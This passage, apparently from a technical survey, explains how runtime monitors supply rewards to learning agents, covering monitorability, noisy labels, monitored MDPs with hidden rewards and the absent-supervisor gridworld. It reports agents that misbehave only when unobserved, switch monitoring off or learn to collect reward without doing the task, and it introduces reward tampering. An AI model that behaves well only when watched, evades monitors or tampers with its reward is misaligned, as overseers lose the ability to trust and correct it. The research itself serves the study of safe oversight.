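The Boolean monitor beat the graded one only in Frozen Lake, where an agent crosses a grid with holes in it, and the gap was 3.2 points. Adalat and Belardinelli used the same rules and the same true-or-false labels for both monitors, and with such labels the two logics give the same values. The gap must therefore come from the implementation or from chance. Chance remains possible even though the printed margins of error are only about 0.1 points. Margins this narrow are what one would get by treating all million episodes as independent, but episodes from the same agent are not, so the true uncertainty is larger. The printed rules also can't be quite the ones that Adalat and Belardinelli intended. They describe one rule as a penalty for falling into a hole, but the printed version attaches −10 to "always out of the holes", which by their definitions would penalize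 the agent for every step on which it stays safe.

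## What a log of visited states can and cannot reveal

Even with the right rule and sensible weights, a monitor has only its log to determine whether an agent has satisfied the rule. For some rules, a few entries are enough to settle this permanently. Others cannot be settled however long the log grows, and some depend on facts that no log of visited states contains.

### Rules that a finite log can settle

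Bollig's lecture notes *Runtime Verification* (2026) classify rules by whether finitely many steps of a run can settle that a rule was broken or satisfied. A rule is a safety property if every run that breaks it does so within finitely many steps, and no later step can undo the violation. The household robot's bedroom rule is an example. A rule is a co-safety property if every run that satisfies it does so within finitely many steps, and no later step can undo the success. An example is the rule that the mug eventually reaches the sink.

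A finite log can neither prove nor refute that a program eventually grants every request, because the program may still grant a request that is pending when the log ends, and a later request may wait forever. Grosen, Kauffman and colleagues give this example in *Time for Timed Monitorability* (2025), for a program that controls access to a shared resource, and they call monitoring such a rule futile.

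Researchers use the term monitorability for the property this rule lacks. A rule is strongly monitorable if, whatever has happened so far, some continuation would produce a final verdict. It is weakly monitorable if at least one possible log produces a final verdict. Safety and co-safety properties are all strongly monitorable. So are some rules outside both classes, such as "either the mug reaches the sink at some point, or the robot stays out of the bedroom for ever", which putting the mug in the sink would settle at any time. "If the robot starts in the kitchen, it keeps returning there for ever" is only weakly monitorable, because the first entry settles it if the robot starts in the hall, but no log can settle it if the robot starts in the kitchen. Even strong monitorability means only that a verdict remains possible, so a robot can stay out of the bedroom for years without the monitor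 reaching one.

Adding a deadline can make a rule useful to monitor when it otherwise would not be. "Every request is answered within 745 milliseconds" is a safety property, because a violation is final once the time has run out. The monitor needs a clock as well as a log, since the violation is the absence of an event. In one of Grosen and colleagues' examples, event a must occur within 10 time units and event b must not occur within 20. After a at time 3 and some other event at time 7, the verdict is still open at time 13. By time 22 the rule is satisfied, although no new event has arrived. A monitor that runs only when a new log entry arrives would miss this. The deadline also makes the rule stricter, because an answer after 746 milliseconds now counts as a violation.

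Designers can check monitorability before training starts. Bollig proves that an algorithm can decide whether a rule in temporal logic is monitorable when the system has a finite-state model. For rules with clocks, Grosen and colleagues give an algorithm that works if the rule is given as a deterministic automaton, and prove that no algorithm works for nondeterministic automata in general.

### What ending the episode changes

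Training episodes end, and a finished log has no continuations, so every LTLf formula is either true or false on it. For example, G(request → F answer) means that an answer occurs at or after the last request.

This makes the rule checkable, but the verdict depends on where the episode stops. Suppose an episode has 100 steps and answering a request takes three. A request at step 99 counts against an agent that has answered every earlier request promptly. An agent that ignores all requests until step 100 and gives a single answer there passes, because that answer comes after every request. If the agent can end the episode itself, it can also learn to stop when the verdict is good.

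The four verdicts of De Giacomo and colleagues allow a finer reward. During the episode, this formula switches between temporarily true and temporarily false, and its verdict never becomes permanent. A designer can deduct a point for every step at which it is temporarily false, so that a late answer loses more points than a quick one. But the deduction is the same whether one person or ten are waiting, because the formula has only one truth value at each step. To deduct points for each person waiting, the designer needs a monitor that counts them.

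### What the labels leave out

Suppose the monitor logs which room the household robot is in, but has no label for breaking a mug. Whether any monitor could detect a breakage from this log depends on what the robot does afterwards. Bollig works through several abstract systems with errors that the observer cannot see directly.

If the robot always drives to the bin two steps after a breakage and never goes there otherwise, a visit to the bin reveals the breakage. If it always goes eventually but the delay has no limit, the visit still reveals the breakage, but the episode may end before the robot gets there. If the robot carries on exactly as before, the logs with and without a breakage are identical, so no rule over these labels can distinguish them.

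Bollig calls a system diagnosable if the observer eventually detects every error. The observer has to know in advance how the system behaves after an error, but a learning agent changes its behaviour. If the monitor penalizes visits to the bin, the robot can learn to leave the pieces on the floor, and the log will then lack the visits that the monitor used as evidence.

Many side effects go unrecorded in this way because a designer writes labels only for effects she foresees. She must still decide how large a penalty to give the effects she does foresee. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) quote an earlier remark in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* about how hard it is to put a sum of money on scuffing a wall or dropping a clean fork.

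The log also does not record why an agent acted as it did. One robot may take the corridor because it has learned that it loses points for entering the bedroom, and another because the bedroom door is shut. Their logs are the same, so the monitor gives them the same reward, and the difference shows only when the door is open. Reading a language model's written reasoning along with its actions can provide some further evidence of motive, as a later section describes. The log also does not cover periods when the monitor is off, which the next section discusses.

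### Rules that compare several runs

Suppose an agent that screens job applications must treat men and women alike. A log of its decision about one woman can't show whether it follows this rule, because the log can't record what the agent would have decided about a man with the same application. Two logs can show that the agent broke the rule if the applications match in everything except sex and the decisions differ.

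A hyperproperty is a rule about sets of runs. According to *The Complexity of Monitoring Hyperproperties* (2021), most security rules about confidentiality and information flow are hyperproperties. The standard example is non-interference, which requires that secret inputs do not affect public outputs.

*Quantitative Information Flow as Safety and Liveness Hyperproperties* (2012) sorts such rules by how many runs it takes to refute them. An ordinary safety property takes one run, and non-interference takes two. Limits on how much a program leaks can take more. If leakage is measured by min-entropy, refuting a limit of q bits takes 2^q + 1 runs when q is a whole number, so a 3-bit limit takes nine. If leakage is measured using Shannon's measure of information, no fixed number of runs is always enough.

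A monitor for a hyperproperty, a rule that relates multiple runs, has to keep old logs and compare each new one with them, whereas a monitor for an ordinary rule can usually discard a log once it has a verdict. After 1,000 runs, there are 499,500 pairs of logs. RVHyper, a tool described in *Efficient Monitoring of Hyperproperties using Prefix Trees* (2021), can detect insecure flows of information by comparing observed runs, without access to the program's source code.

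Turning the result into a reward is also difficult. When two decisions differ, neither run is wrong by itself, so it is unclear which one should lose points. The agent's policy may have changed between the two runs, so the difference may reflect learning rather than unequal treatment. If the policy is partly random, two identical applicants can receive different decisions.

One remedy is self-composition, in which a designer runs two copies of the system and treats the pair as a single run, which an ordinary monitor can then check. For the screening agent, this means giving the same policy the same application twice, with only the sex changed, and penalizing any difference in the result. This is easy with text files or a simulator, but impossible in a real house, where nobody can replay an afternoon with one detail changed.

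### Objectives that no reward can express

Even with a complete and correct log, a designer may be unable to turn an objective into a reward. Abel and colleagues study when this is possible for rewards that depend only on the current state, the action and the next state. In one version, the designer names a set of acceptable policies and wants a reward that makes all of them optimal and every other policy strictly worse.

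They give an example with two states and two actions, in which the agent must use each action in exactly one state. For instance, a robot alternates between the kitchen and the hall, and can clean or recharge in each. Its owner wants it to clean one room and recharge in the other, and doesn't mind which. If "clean the kitchen, recharge in the hall" is optimal and so is the reverse, then both actions are optimal in both rooms. The robot can therefore also act optimally by recharging in both rooms and cleaning neither.

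Abel and colleagues also drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions. In nearly all of their settings, some of these sets had no suitable reward. They provide an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward or reports that none exists. They also prove that a task can have a suitable reward in each of two environments but no single reward that works in both. A designer may therefore need to know which environment the agent will operate in.

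A monitor with memory removes some of these limits. For the two rooms, it can record what the robot did in the last room and reward it only for doing the other thing in the next. Risk aversion is a similar case. A designer might prefer a policy that reliably earns 5 points to one that earns 11 or nothing with equal chances. The gamble has the higher average, 5.5, so an ordinary agent takes it. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that no reward without memory can express the usual forms of risk aversion. But a monitor that tracks the running total could give its square root as the reward at the end of the episode. The sure policy then earns 2.24 and the gamble 1.66 on average.

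Remembering the visited states does not help a monitor when the objective depends on the probabilities of outcomes. Suppose a robot has one glass of water and two thirsty guests, Ann and Ben, and the owner wants the less favoured guest to have the best possible chance of getting it. Always serving the same guest leaves the other with no chance. Tossing a coin gives each guest a chance of one half, so the owner prefers it to both fixed policies. But every log shows one guest getting the water. Whatever rewards the monitor gives for an "Ann" log and a "Ben" log, the expected reward of the coin toss is their average, which cannot exceed the larger, so at best all three policies tie.

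Skalse and Abate prove a general version of this for rewards without memory. When a designer has several goals, a single reward can reproduce her ranking of policies only if she ranks them by a weighted sum of their average scores on each goal. This rules out a strict order of priorities, except in degenerate cases. It also rules out a cap, such as "as fast as possible, provided that the robot enters the bedroom in at most 1% of runs".

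These results depend on requiring the reward to rank all policies correctly, not just the best one. If the designer only needs one specific policy to be optimal, and that policy uses no randomness or memory, a suitable reward always exists. For example, the designer could reward the agent for copying that policy's actions. Skalse and Abate defend the stricter requirement by arguing that training in complex environments seldom finds the best policy, so the order of the others matters. Rewarding the agent for copying also requires the designer to know the right policy beforehand, which leaves little to learn.

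Skalse and Abate also introduce modal tasks, which concern what the agent could have done. Their example is "you should always be able to return to the start state", and they prove that ordinary rewards typically cannot express such tasks. Suppose the household robot enters the study and stays there until the episode ends. The log shows that the robot did not come back, but not whether the door had locked behind it. A designer with a complete map of the house could add a label for "a way back exists", but that information would come from the map, not from the record of visited rooms.

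### What one wrong label does

Labels can also be false. Ferguson, Logan and Standefer (2026), in *A Formal Framework for Noisy Runtime Verification*, consider four faults between a system and its monitor, in which an entry is lost, duplicated, swapped with its neighbour or changed into a different entry. They note that messages from the Mars Science Laboratory sometimes arrive out of order, and that lost data from drones can cause spurious readings, which engineers have dealt with by tuning monitors by hand.

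How much a logging error matters depends on the monitor's rule. The tray robot's monitor moves from state 0 to state 1 when the log shows the table, then rewards the robot when the log shows the sink. Duplicate entries do no harm here because they don't change the order of the visits. If the "table" entry is lost, the monitor stays in state 0 and the robot gets no reward for delivering its mug. If a corridor entry falsely reads "table", the monitor moves to state 1 and later rewards the robot for bringing an empty tray to the sink. Under this rule, lost entries can make the monitor miss a delivery but can't make it reward one that didn't happen, whereas a false label can cause either error. Duplicates do matter when a rule counts visits. In the letter task of Donnelly and colleagues, a repeated entry for D would add a visit that never took place.

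Ferguson and colleagues introduce a logic that makes such classifications precise. One can use it to state which rules are immune to a given fault, and which rules still have trustworthy verdicts over a faulty channel.

Rules with permanent verdicts are especially vulnerable to sensor errors. Suppose a sensor has a 1 in 1,000 chance at each step of falsely reporting that the robot is in the bedroom. A monitor without memory would wrongly penalize about one step in a thousand, but a monitor for "never in the bedroom" treats the first false report as a permanent violation. Over a 500-step episode, the chance of at least one false report is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 39%. If the monitor also withholds all other rewards after a violation, as Adalat and Belardinelli's does, a robot that never enters the bedroom loses the rest of its reward in about two episodes out of five. Requiring two false reports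 in a row would cut the chance of a false violation to about 0.05% if the errors are independent, but the monitor would then miss any visit that lasts a single step.

A more general remedy is to store a probability for every monitor state instead of choosing one. If the sensor gives a 10% chance that the robot is at the table, the tray monitor puts 10% on state 1 and leaves 90% on state 0. The agent can observe these probabilities, and the monitor can give it the average reward weighted by them. Skurka, Junges and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring* that an earlier monitor, which picked the single most likely hidden state, was less precise than one that considers the whole distribution.

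The probabilities are accurate only if the monitor's assumptions hold. Suppose the robot stands still for ten steps at a spot where the sensor keeps reporting a 10% chance of "table". If the monitor treats the reports as independent, it calculates a 65% chance that the robot has been to the table. But the robot has not moved, so the true chance is still 10%. An agent rewarded according to these probabilities could learn to stay in places where the sensor's readings are uncertain.

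### Estimating risk from uncertain observations

Skurka and colleagues built monitors that estimate how likely a violation is within the next few steps. In their main example, an autonomous plane approaches a runway while vehicles move on the ground, and the monitor receives only noisy estimates of the vehicles' positions. It uses a hidden Markov model of the scene, which has states that the monitor can't observe directly, probabilities for moving between them, and probabilities for the sensor readings in each state.

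Nobody knows the movement probabilities exactly, so Skurka and colleagues learned a range for each from simulated runs. The monitor then calculates the highest risk under any model within those ranges. The ranges soon narrow for frequently visited states but stay wide for a long time for rarely visited ones, where the monitor tends to overestimate the risk. If the true model lies within the ranges, the monitor's risk estimate is never lower than that of an ideal monitor, which uses the true model but receives the same noisy observations.

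In a test with two moving robots, an ordinary learned model with one number per transition underestimated the risk for almost half of the logs. The cautious monitor almost always overestimated it, but it underestimated the risk for some logs in a version of Snakes and Ladders in which the learner lacked some relevant variables. The method also worked poorly on large models. On an airport model with 10,760 states, every learned monitor's estimates were far from the ideal, and a run on a model with 21,520 states exceeded the 12-hour limit.

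Skurka and colleagues used the monitor to raise alarms, not to train an agent, and training would be harder. The learned probability ranges describe the system as it behaved during the simulated runs, but an agent that learns from the monitor changes its behaviour and may leave those ranges. The monitor's caution would also discourage exploration, because it would exaggerate risk most in rarely visited states and the agent would be penalised for entering them. Monitoring might also slow training. One estimate took about 20 milliseconds in the two-robot test, so a million training steps would need over five hours of monitoring unless several monitors ran in parallel.

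### Automata learned from language-agent logs

All the automata so far came from a rule that somebody wrote. Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Automata from Agent Traces*, learned theirs from the logs of agents built on language models. They reduced each message in a log to a short symbol for the activity, such as "search", "edit" or "execute". They built an automaton with one state per activity plus a starting state. They linked two states wherever one activity had followed the other, but dropped most links that occurred only once. Across 12 datasets, the automata had between 7 and 43 states.

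Such an automaton stores only the last activity. It can recover from a wrong symbol as soon as it reads correct ones again, whereas the tray robot's monitor can carry an error through the rest of the run. When Cho and colleagues replaced 10% of the symbols in SWE-agent logs at random, the share of steps the automaton could follow fell from 99.9% to 82%. But the automaton could never check a rule like "table, then sink", because its state would no longer record the table once the robot was in the corridor.

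The automaton describes what agents usually do, which may not be what they should do. Failed runs followed the same links as successful ones, so checking whether a run fitted the automaton gave almost no information about whether it succeeded. Cho and colleagues had more success with measures of how a run moved through the automaton, such as the cycle rate, which reflects how much the agent loops.

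The simulated monitor flags a run when its cycle rate passes a threshold. It was tested on logs from SWE-agent, a system that tries to fix reported software problems. The last column of the table is calculated from the study's percentages and the size of the test set, about 337 failed runs and 63 successful ones.

| Threshold | Failures caught | Flagged runs that really failed | Successful runs flagged |
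|---|---|---|---|
| Flag every run | 100% | 84.3% | 100% |
| 0.750 | 85.2% | 86.4% | about 71% |
| 0.842 | 65.3% | 90.5% | about 37% |
| 0.917 | 38.9% | 95.6% | about 10% |
| 0.957 | 11.3% | 100% | 0% |

At the lowest threshold, the monitor catches 85.2% of failures with a precision (the share of alarms that are real) of 86.4%. Flagging every run would be almost as precise, because 84.3% of the runs fail, and the monitor wrongly flags about 45 of the 63 successful runs. At the highest threshold, it raises no false alarms but catches only about one failure in nine. With only 63 successful runs to test on, the true false positive rate at that threshold could still be close to 5%.

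The same kind of monitor did worse on some other datasets. On SWE-smith, a synthetic set of coding runs, it caught every failure with a precision of 16.0%, which was no better than flagging everything. On retail customer-service tasks, its alarms were slightly less accurate than random ones. A more elaborate classifier also used details such as message lengths and error rates. On ATBench, a safety benchmark with roughly equal numbers of safe and unsafe runs, it correctly ranked a safe run against an unsafe one 89% of the time. Cho and colleagues did not use any of these scores as a reward, so the results don't show how an agent would respond to being penalized for looping.

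### When violations are rare

In most settings where safety matters, violations are far rarer than SWE-agent's failures. Suppose 0.1% of runs contain a violation, and a monitor catches 95% of them and wrongly flags 5% of acceptable runs. Out of 100,000 runs, 100 contain a violation, and the monitor flags 95 of these. It also flags 4,995 of the 99,900 acceptable runs, so only about 2% of its 5,090 alarms are real.

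If each alarm is a penalty, about 98% of the penalties go to acceptable runs. If the false alarms are random, the penalties still give the agent an incentive to avoid violations. With a penalty of 1 point, a run with a violation loses 0.95 points on average and an acceptable run loses 0.05, so the agent gains 0.90 points on average by avoiding the violation. But a batch of 1,000 runs contains one violation on average and about 50 false alarms, so the learning algorithm may need a great many runs to detect this difference amid the noise.

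The share of alarms that are real also falls as the agent learns to avoid violations. If half of all runs contain violations at the start of training, 95% of the alarms are real. Once violations fall to 5% of runs, half of the alarms are real, and at 0.1% of runs, only 2% are, as calculated above. The average penalty for a violation stays the same throughout, but a person who reviews the alarms will find fewer real ones as the agent improves.

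False alarms do more harm when they cluster. Suppose the robot passes the bedroom door in 5% of acceptable runs, and the monitor flags all of these but no other acceptable runs. The overall false positive rate is still 5%, but the robot is now penalized every time it passes the door and only 95% of the times it goes in. It will learn to avoid that part of the corridor, and if it has to go there, the penalty won't discourage it from entering the bedroom.

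A large penalty can also make doing nothing the best policy. Suppose a delivery earns 1 point, and the monitor wrongly flags 5% of deliveries but never flags a robot that stands still. With a penalty of 100 points, false alarms subtract an average of 5 points per delivery, five times what the delivery earns. With any penalty above 20 points, this robot would learn to stand still.

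## What agents learn when the monitor is not always watching

A monitor may not always observe the agent while it is running. For example, the household robot's owner may go out to work, or a camera may cover the kitchen but not the hall. The robot can do as much damage during these gaps as at any other time, but it gets no feedback. What it learns from them depends on how its learning algorithm treats the missing reward.

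### Monitored Markov decision processes

*Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues, 2024) extends the ordinary MDP to cover such gaps. Its model, the Mon-MDP, runs an environment and a monitor side by side. The environment has states, actions and rewards as usual. The monitor has its own states (the owner is home or out), actions (the robot asks the owner to watch) and rewards, which are often negative (a penalty for interrupting the owner). Events in the environment can also change the monitor's state, such as when the robot drives into the hall and leaves a sensor's range.

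At each step the environment produces a reward r_env for what the agent has just done. The agent receives either a number from the monitor, normally r_env itself, or the symbol ⊥, which means "no reward shown". It always receives the monitor's own reward, r_mon. Its task is to maximize the discounted sum of

r_env + r_mon

over all steps, including the steps at which r_env stayed hidden.

"Monitor" has a narrower meaning here than in the earlier sections, where the monitor computed the reward. In a Mon-MDP, the environment assigns a reward to every action, and the monitor only determines what the agent sees of that reward.

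Parisi and colleagues illustrate the difference with a robot that spills water while its owner is out. In a Mon-MDP, the spill has the same negative reward whether or not anyone finds it. In an ordinary MDP with a delayed penalty, the owner comes home and scolds the robot for the wet floor, but the robot avoids the penalty if the water dries first or if it learns to spill where the owner won't look.

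### Why a missing reward is not a reward of zero

Suppose the robot can take a shortcut across the carpet with wet wheels. The robot always receives a reward of 0.5 for the time this saves. The damage to the carpet is worth −1, but the robot receives this penalty only when the owner is home, which is 30% of the time. The true value of the shortcut is 0.5 − 1 = −0.5, so the robot should go round the carpet.

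A robot that counts silence as zero calculates an average penalty of 0.3 × 1 = 0.3, values the short cut at 0.5 − 0.3 = +0.2, and takes it. The owner could correct this by raising the penalty above 0.5 / 0.3, or about 1.67, but only if the robot cannot tell whether she is home. If it can, it learns two values for the short cut, −0.5 when she is home and +0.5 when she is out. It then crosses the carpet only when she is out, and a larger penalty cannot stop it because it receives no penalty on those days.

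Parisi and colleagues used a nine-cell grid to test five ways of handling the missing reward when an agent is not monitored. The agent received 1 for reaching the goal and −10 for entering certain cells, and each monitored step reduced its reward by 0.2. In one version, the agent could ask for monitoring at any step. In another, it had to press a button in the grid to switch monitoring on or off. They trained each learner 100 times, and it settled on the same behaviour in every run.

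| Treatment of a missing reward | Agent asks for monitoring | Agent uses a button |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as zero | Crosses penalty cells unmonitored, then asks for monitoring at the goal | Presses the button and goes to the goal, without avoiding penalty cells |
| Skip the update | Asks for monitoring at every step | Acts at random whenever the monitor is off |
| Learn separate values for r_env and r_mon, maximize their sum | Optimal | Runs into a wall in the starting cell if the monitor is on |
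| Learn separate values, put r_env first | Optimal | Never switches the monitor off |
| Estimate the missing reward | Optimal | Optimal |

The last learner keeps a table of the average reward it has observed for each environment state and action, and uses the table's entry whenever it receives ⊥. The table does not record the monitor's state, so once the robot has been penalized for wet wheels with the owner at home, it uses the same entry of −1 when she is out.

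Parisi and colleagues prove that this learner finds an optimal policy under three conditions. The agent must be able to get from any situation to any other, so that it can keep trying everything. Every environment reward must be visible in at least one situation. The monitor must also be truthful, meaning that any reward it shows is the real one. In one of their examples, a monitor breaks this third condition by clipping all rewards to between −1 and 1, a common engineering practice, which makes a bad loop look as good as the best one.

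An optimal policy may not be what an overseer would want. In the button grid, the agent loses 0.2 reward for each step the monitor is on, so the best policy switches it off on the way to the goal. The agent has learned to behave well without the monitor, but in a log this would look the same as evasion. A designer can remove the incentive to switch it off by dropping the penalty or by adding a small reward while the monitor is on.

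### Looking for rewards that are hard to see

The reward table is useful only once the agent has filled it in, and ordinary exploration methods can fail to do that. Many of them rely on optimism, in which the agent assumes that anything untried will earn a high reward. It then tries the option and lowers its estimate if the reward is smaller than expected, but it never lowers the estimate if the reward stays hidden.

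*Exploration With Partially Observable Rewards* (Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling, 2024) describes a corridor with a small coin next to where the agent starts and a large coin at the far end. The agent observes a coin's value only if it has first pressed a button, which carries a penalty. An optimistic agent assumes that both coins are highly valuable, so it takes the nearer one without pressing the button. Because it doesn't observe the reward, it learns nothing about the coin's value and does the same in every episode.

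Their remedy separates exploring from collecting reward. The agent counts how often it has tried each action in each state and finds N, the count for the state-action pair it has tried least. If log(t)/N is above a threshold at step t, the agent goes to that state and tries that action. Otherwise it follows the best policy it knows. To learn how to reach each pair, the agent uses a signal it generates itself, which is 1 on arrival and 0 elsewhere, so no monitor can hide it. They prove that the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often, while the share of time it spends exploring shrinks towards zero.

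They compared this method with five others on several small grids, using monitors that hid rewards in different ways. One monitor hid each non-zero reward half the time at random. To see rewards under two others, the agent had to find whichever of several experts was available or make a correct sequence of penalized requests. Only the new method found the optimal policy in the vast majority of runs for every grid and monitor. Optimism worked best when all rewards were visible and nothing happened by chance, but it failed when half of them were hidden at random.

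The drawback is that the agent has to try every action, including harmful ones. With a threshold of 1 and natural logarithms, after a million steps the agent must have tried every action in every state about 14 times. This does no harm in a simulated grid, but a household robot would have to drive over the carpet with wet wheels about 14 times for every combination of position and monitor state.

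### Assuming the worst about what can never be seen

An agent may never be able to see some rewards, for example because no sensor covers a room. It then cannot learn by exploring whether an action in that room is good or bad, so no algorithm can guarantee an optimal policy. In *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (2025), Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues aim for the policy that does best if every reward that can never be seen takes its lowest possible value.

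In one example, an agent can go to gold bars above it, a snake to its right, or something to its left that it can never see, which may be another snake or a treasure worth more than the gold. The agent takes the gold even if the treasure is there, because it has no way of finding out.

An agent that assumed the worst from the start would never look for rewards that are merely hard to see. The algorithm therefore alternates between two kinds of episode. In an "optimize" episode, the agent assumes the worst about every environment reward it has not yet seen, and otherwise acts on optimistic estimates. In an "observe" episode, it goes looking for unseen rewards. If it has tried something n times without being shown a reward, it puts the chance of seeing one next time at no more than

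1 − e^(−c/n),

where the constant c sets how persistent it is. With c = 3, the limit is 95% after one failure and about 5% after 60, so the agent gradually gives up.

Kazemipour and colleagues prove the first guarantee for Mon-MDPs that holds after a finite number of steps. With high probability, the agent's policy is within ε of the worst-case optimum at all but roughly

S · A · H / (ε³ (1 − γ)⁵ ρ)

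steps, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors. S and A are the numbers of states and actions, H is the longest possible episode, and ρ is the lowest chance of seeing any reward that can be seen at all. A sensor that works 5% of the time therefore raises the limit by a factor of 20 compared with one that always works. They also show, in a simpler setting, that no algorithm can do essentially better than this dependence on ρ. As a forecast of training time the formula is of little use, since at their discount factor of 0.99 the term in γ alone contributes a factor of ten billion. In their experiments they tuned the settings by hand.

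The algorithm did better than the directed exploration of Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling on 43 of 48 benchmark tasks and about equally well on the other five. In one grid, a working monitor showed the reward only 5% of the time, and the agent still found the worst-case optimum. It needed 30% fewer steps on average when the researchers told it in advance how the monitor worked.

That grid also contained cells whose rewards were never visible. The new agent learned to avoid them, while the older one kept visiting them. The test somewhat favoured the new algorithm, which assumes the worst about unseen rewards, because the hidden rewards were in fact −10, the lowest possible value. Kazemipour and colleagues add in a footnote that the older method also converges on such tasks if its reward estimates start low instead of at random. Pessimism about unseen rewards therefore seems to matter more here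 than the rest of the algorithm.

The worst-case rule can also keep the robot from doing useful work. If no sensor covers the study, the rule treats everything the robot could do there as equally terrible, so the robot stays out even when its owner wants the floor cleaned.

### Generalizing from the watched half of a room

A person who has seen the robot scolded for spilling water in the kitchen would expect it to be scolded for spilling water in the study too. An agent that learns rewards in a table can't make that inference, because it treats every state separately. Mohammedalamen and Bowling (2026), in *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)*, replaced the table with a neural network that predicts rewards from what the agent observes.

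In one experiment, an agent waters eight plants in a room of 100 cells, with more than 10²¹ possible states. It earns 1 for watering a dry plant, and loses 1 for watering a wet one and 0.2 for spilling water on the floor. When agents could ask for monitoring in exchange for a penalty, one with a reward network soon stopped asking and came close to the best possible return. An agent that treated hidden rewards as zero kept asking constantly. Another, which ignored steps where the reward was hidden, asked whenever it watered something.

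They then made rewards visible only in the left half of the room. In theory this problem has no solution, because nothing in the agent's experience rules out that plants on the right should stay dry. But the agent watered plants on both sides about equally well. Its reward predictions were also about as accurate on the right as on the left; the ratio of the two errors was 1.004.

In the next experiment, cacti appeared only in the right half, and the agent lost a point for watering one. It never saw this penalty, so it had no evidence that it should stop. It watered the cacti about as often as the plants, although the two looked different in its observations.

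To make the agent more careful, Mohammedalamen and Bowling trained 500 reward networks from different random starting points. The networks tend to predict similar rewards for familiar plants and different rewards for unfamiliar ones. At each step of computing the policy, the algorithm draws ten networks and uses only the most pessimistic one, or the average of the five most pessimistic.

They tested this in a garden where the agent could see the rewards for both plants and cacti on the left, and met five new kinds of plant on the right. The program encoded one of these as the exact inverse of a cactus, and the ordinary agent watered it 4.0 times per episode (confidence interval 0.8 to 8.0). The cautious agents watered it about a fifth as often, and watered ordinary plants 16% to 30% more often than before. The evidence for caution comes largely from this one plant, because the ordinary agent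 hardly ever watered the other four. They do not report whether caution would have saved the cacti in the earlier experiment, where the agent had never seen a cactus penalized.

### The absent-supervisor test

All these remedies assume that the designer has chosen to build an agent that maximizes rewards it cannot see. Most reinforcement learning algorithms instead maximize the numbers they receive, and an experiment older than the Mon-MDP shows the consequences of doing so.

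*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) introduced a set of small test environments, including one called "absent supervisor". The agent has to reach a goal worth 50 points and loses 1 point per step. The short route crosses a yellow tile. A supervisor is present in half of the episodes, chosen at random, and the agent can observe whether the supervisor is there. It loses 30 points for crossing the tile if the supervisor is present and nothing otherwise. Leike and colleagues compared the problem to the diesel cars that ran more cleanly when they detected an emissions test. A hidden score, which the agent never receives, deducts the 30 points every time the agent crosses the tile. In a version of the test described in *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026), an unsupervised agent that takes the short route receives 47 points, but its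 hidden score is 17.

Leike and colleagues trained two leading algorithms of the time, A2C and Rainbow, on all their environments. With some tuning, both learned to earn the visible reward quite well, but they did poorly on the hidden score in environments where it differed from the visible reward. Leike and colleagues had expected this, since neither algorithm has a way to pursue a score it doesn't receive.

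Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, repeated the test with language models, which read the grid as text. They first tested four models without training them on the task. GPT-5-mini averaged 28.1 points on the visible reward and 13.4 on the hidden score, and the other three showed similar gaps.

These gaps do not show that the models took advantage of the supervisor's absence. The two scores differ only by the 30 points for each unsupervised crossing, so a gap of 14.7 means about one crossing per unsupervised episode. But Çağatan and Zhao report that the models took the short route with or without the supervisor. The prompts also didn't mention rewards, so the models had no information that the tile was bad.

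The training runs are better evidence. Çağatan and Zhao trained four smaller models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, on the visible reward. Before training, the models did badly on both the visible reward and the hidden score, with no comparable gap between the two. After training, the two better runs of the 7-billion-parameter model received about 25 points of visible reward, with a hidden score of about 10. The 14-billion-parameter model received about 40, with a hidden score of about 25.

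An agent that crossed the tile in every episode would lose 30 points half the time, so it could receive at most 35 on average. The 14-billion model received more, so it must have gone round the tile in at least some supervised episodes. Its gap of 15 suggests that it crossed in practically every unsupervised one. If so, it had learned to behave well only when watched. However, the figures are approximate and come from a single run that Çağatan and Zhao stopped early to save money.

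The paper attributes the results to poor exploration, with the models settling on the short route before they discover the safe one. None of the four attempted fixes closed the gap: finer credit for individual steps, prompts that encouraged exploration, a longer memory of past moves, and a bonus for randomness.

Better exploration could not have closed the gap completely. An agent that always goes round the tile receives about 40 points, and its hidden score is also about 40. An agent that goes round only when supervised receives about 44 points, but its hidden score is about 29. An ordinary learner that explores more thoroughly is more likely to find the second policy, because that policy brings it more points.

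### Changing what the learner receives

An agent trained on this test cannot distinguish "no penalty" from "no penalty shown", because the environment sends a zero in both cases. Even the reward table of Parisi and colleagues would be inaccurate with such data. It would average the −30s and the zeros and estimate the tile's reward at −15, which is still enough to make the detour worthwhile. In the carpet example, where the owner is home only 30% of the time, it would estimate the reward for damage at −0.3, and the robot would take the short cut. To learn the true value, the agent needs a signal that distinguishes an unobserved reward from a reward of zero, and a reward estimate that does not depend on whether anyone is watching. Whoever trains the agent can provide both. An outside authority that only adds rewards to somebody else's agent, as with the restraining bolt, cannot make the agent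 treat unobserved rewards as unknown.

Leike and colleagues suggested two other approaches. A trainer could penalize the agent in proportion to how much its actions reveal about whether the supervisor is present. Or the supervisor could inspect at random times unknown to the agent. Random inspection works only if the chance of an inspection times the penalty exceeds what the agent gains by misbehaving. In the grid, a 50% chance of losing 30 points is an average loss of 15, which exceeds the roughly 7 points the short cut saves. On the carpet, a 30% chance of losing 1 point does not outweigh a gain of 0.5.

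The method in *Parenting* (2019), which trains agents with human input, gives no signal for unsupervised actions. An agent learned from 50 queries in a version of the test where the supervisor was always present, so it never experienced a crossing without a penalty. When the supervisor was removed, its policy stayed optimal in 96 of 100 trials. In the other four, the change in the grid's appearance led the agent to walk into a wall.

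## How agents can tamper with the reward process

The learning methods in the previous section depend on an accurate monitor, but some agents can corrupt theirs. The household robot's monitor runs on the robot's own computer and takes its labels from the robot's sensors. A robot with enough control over its hardware could therefore collect points without moving the mug, either by changing the program that turns labels into points or by changing the sensor data that program receives. Everitt and colleagues call the first reward function tampering and the second input tampering. Both differ from gaming an intact monitor, which the next section covers.

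### Rocks and diamonds

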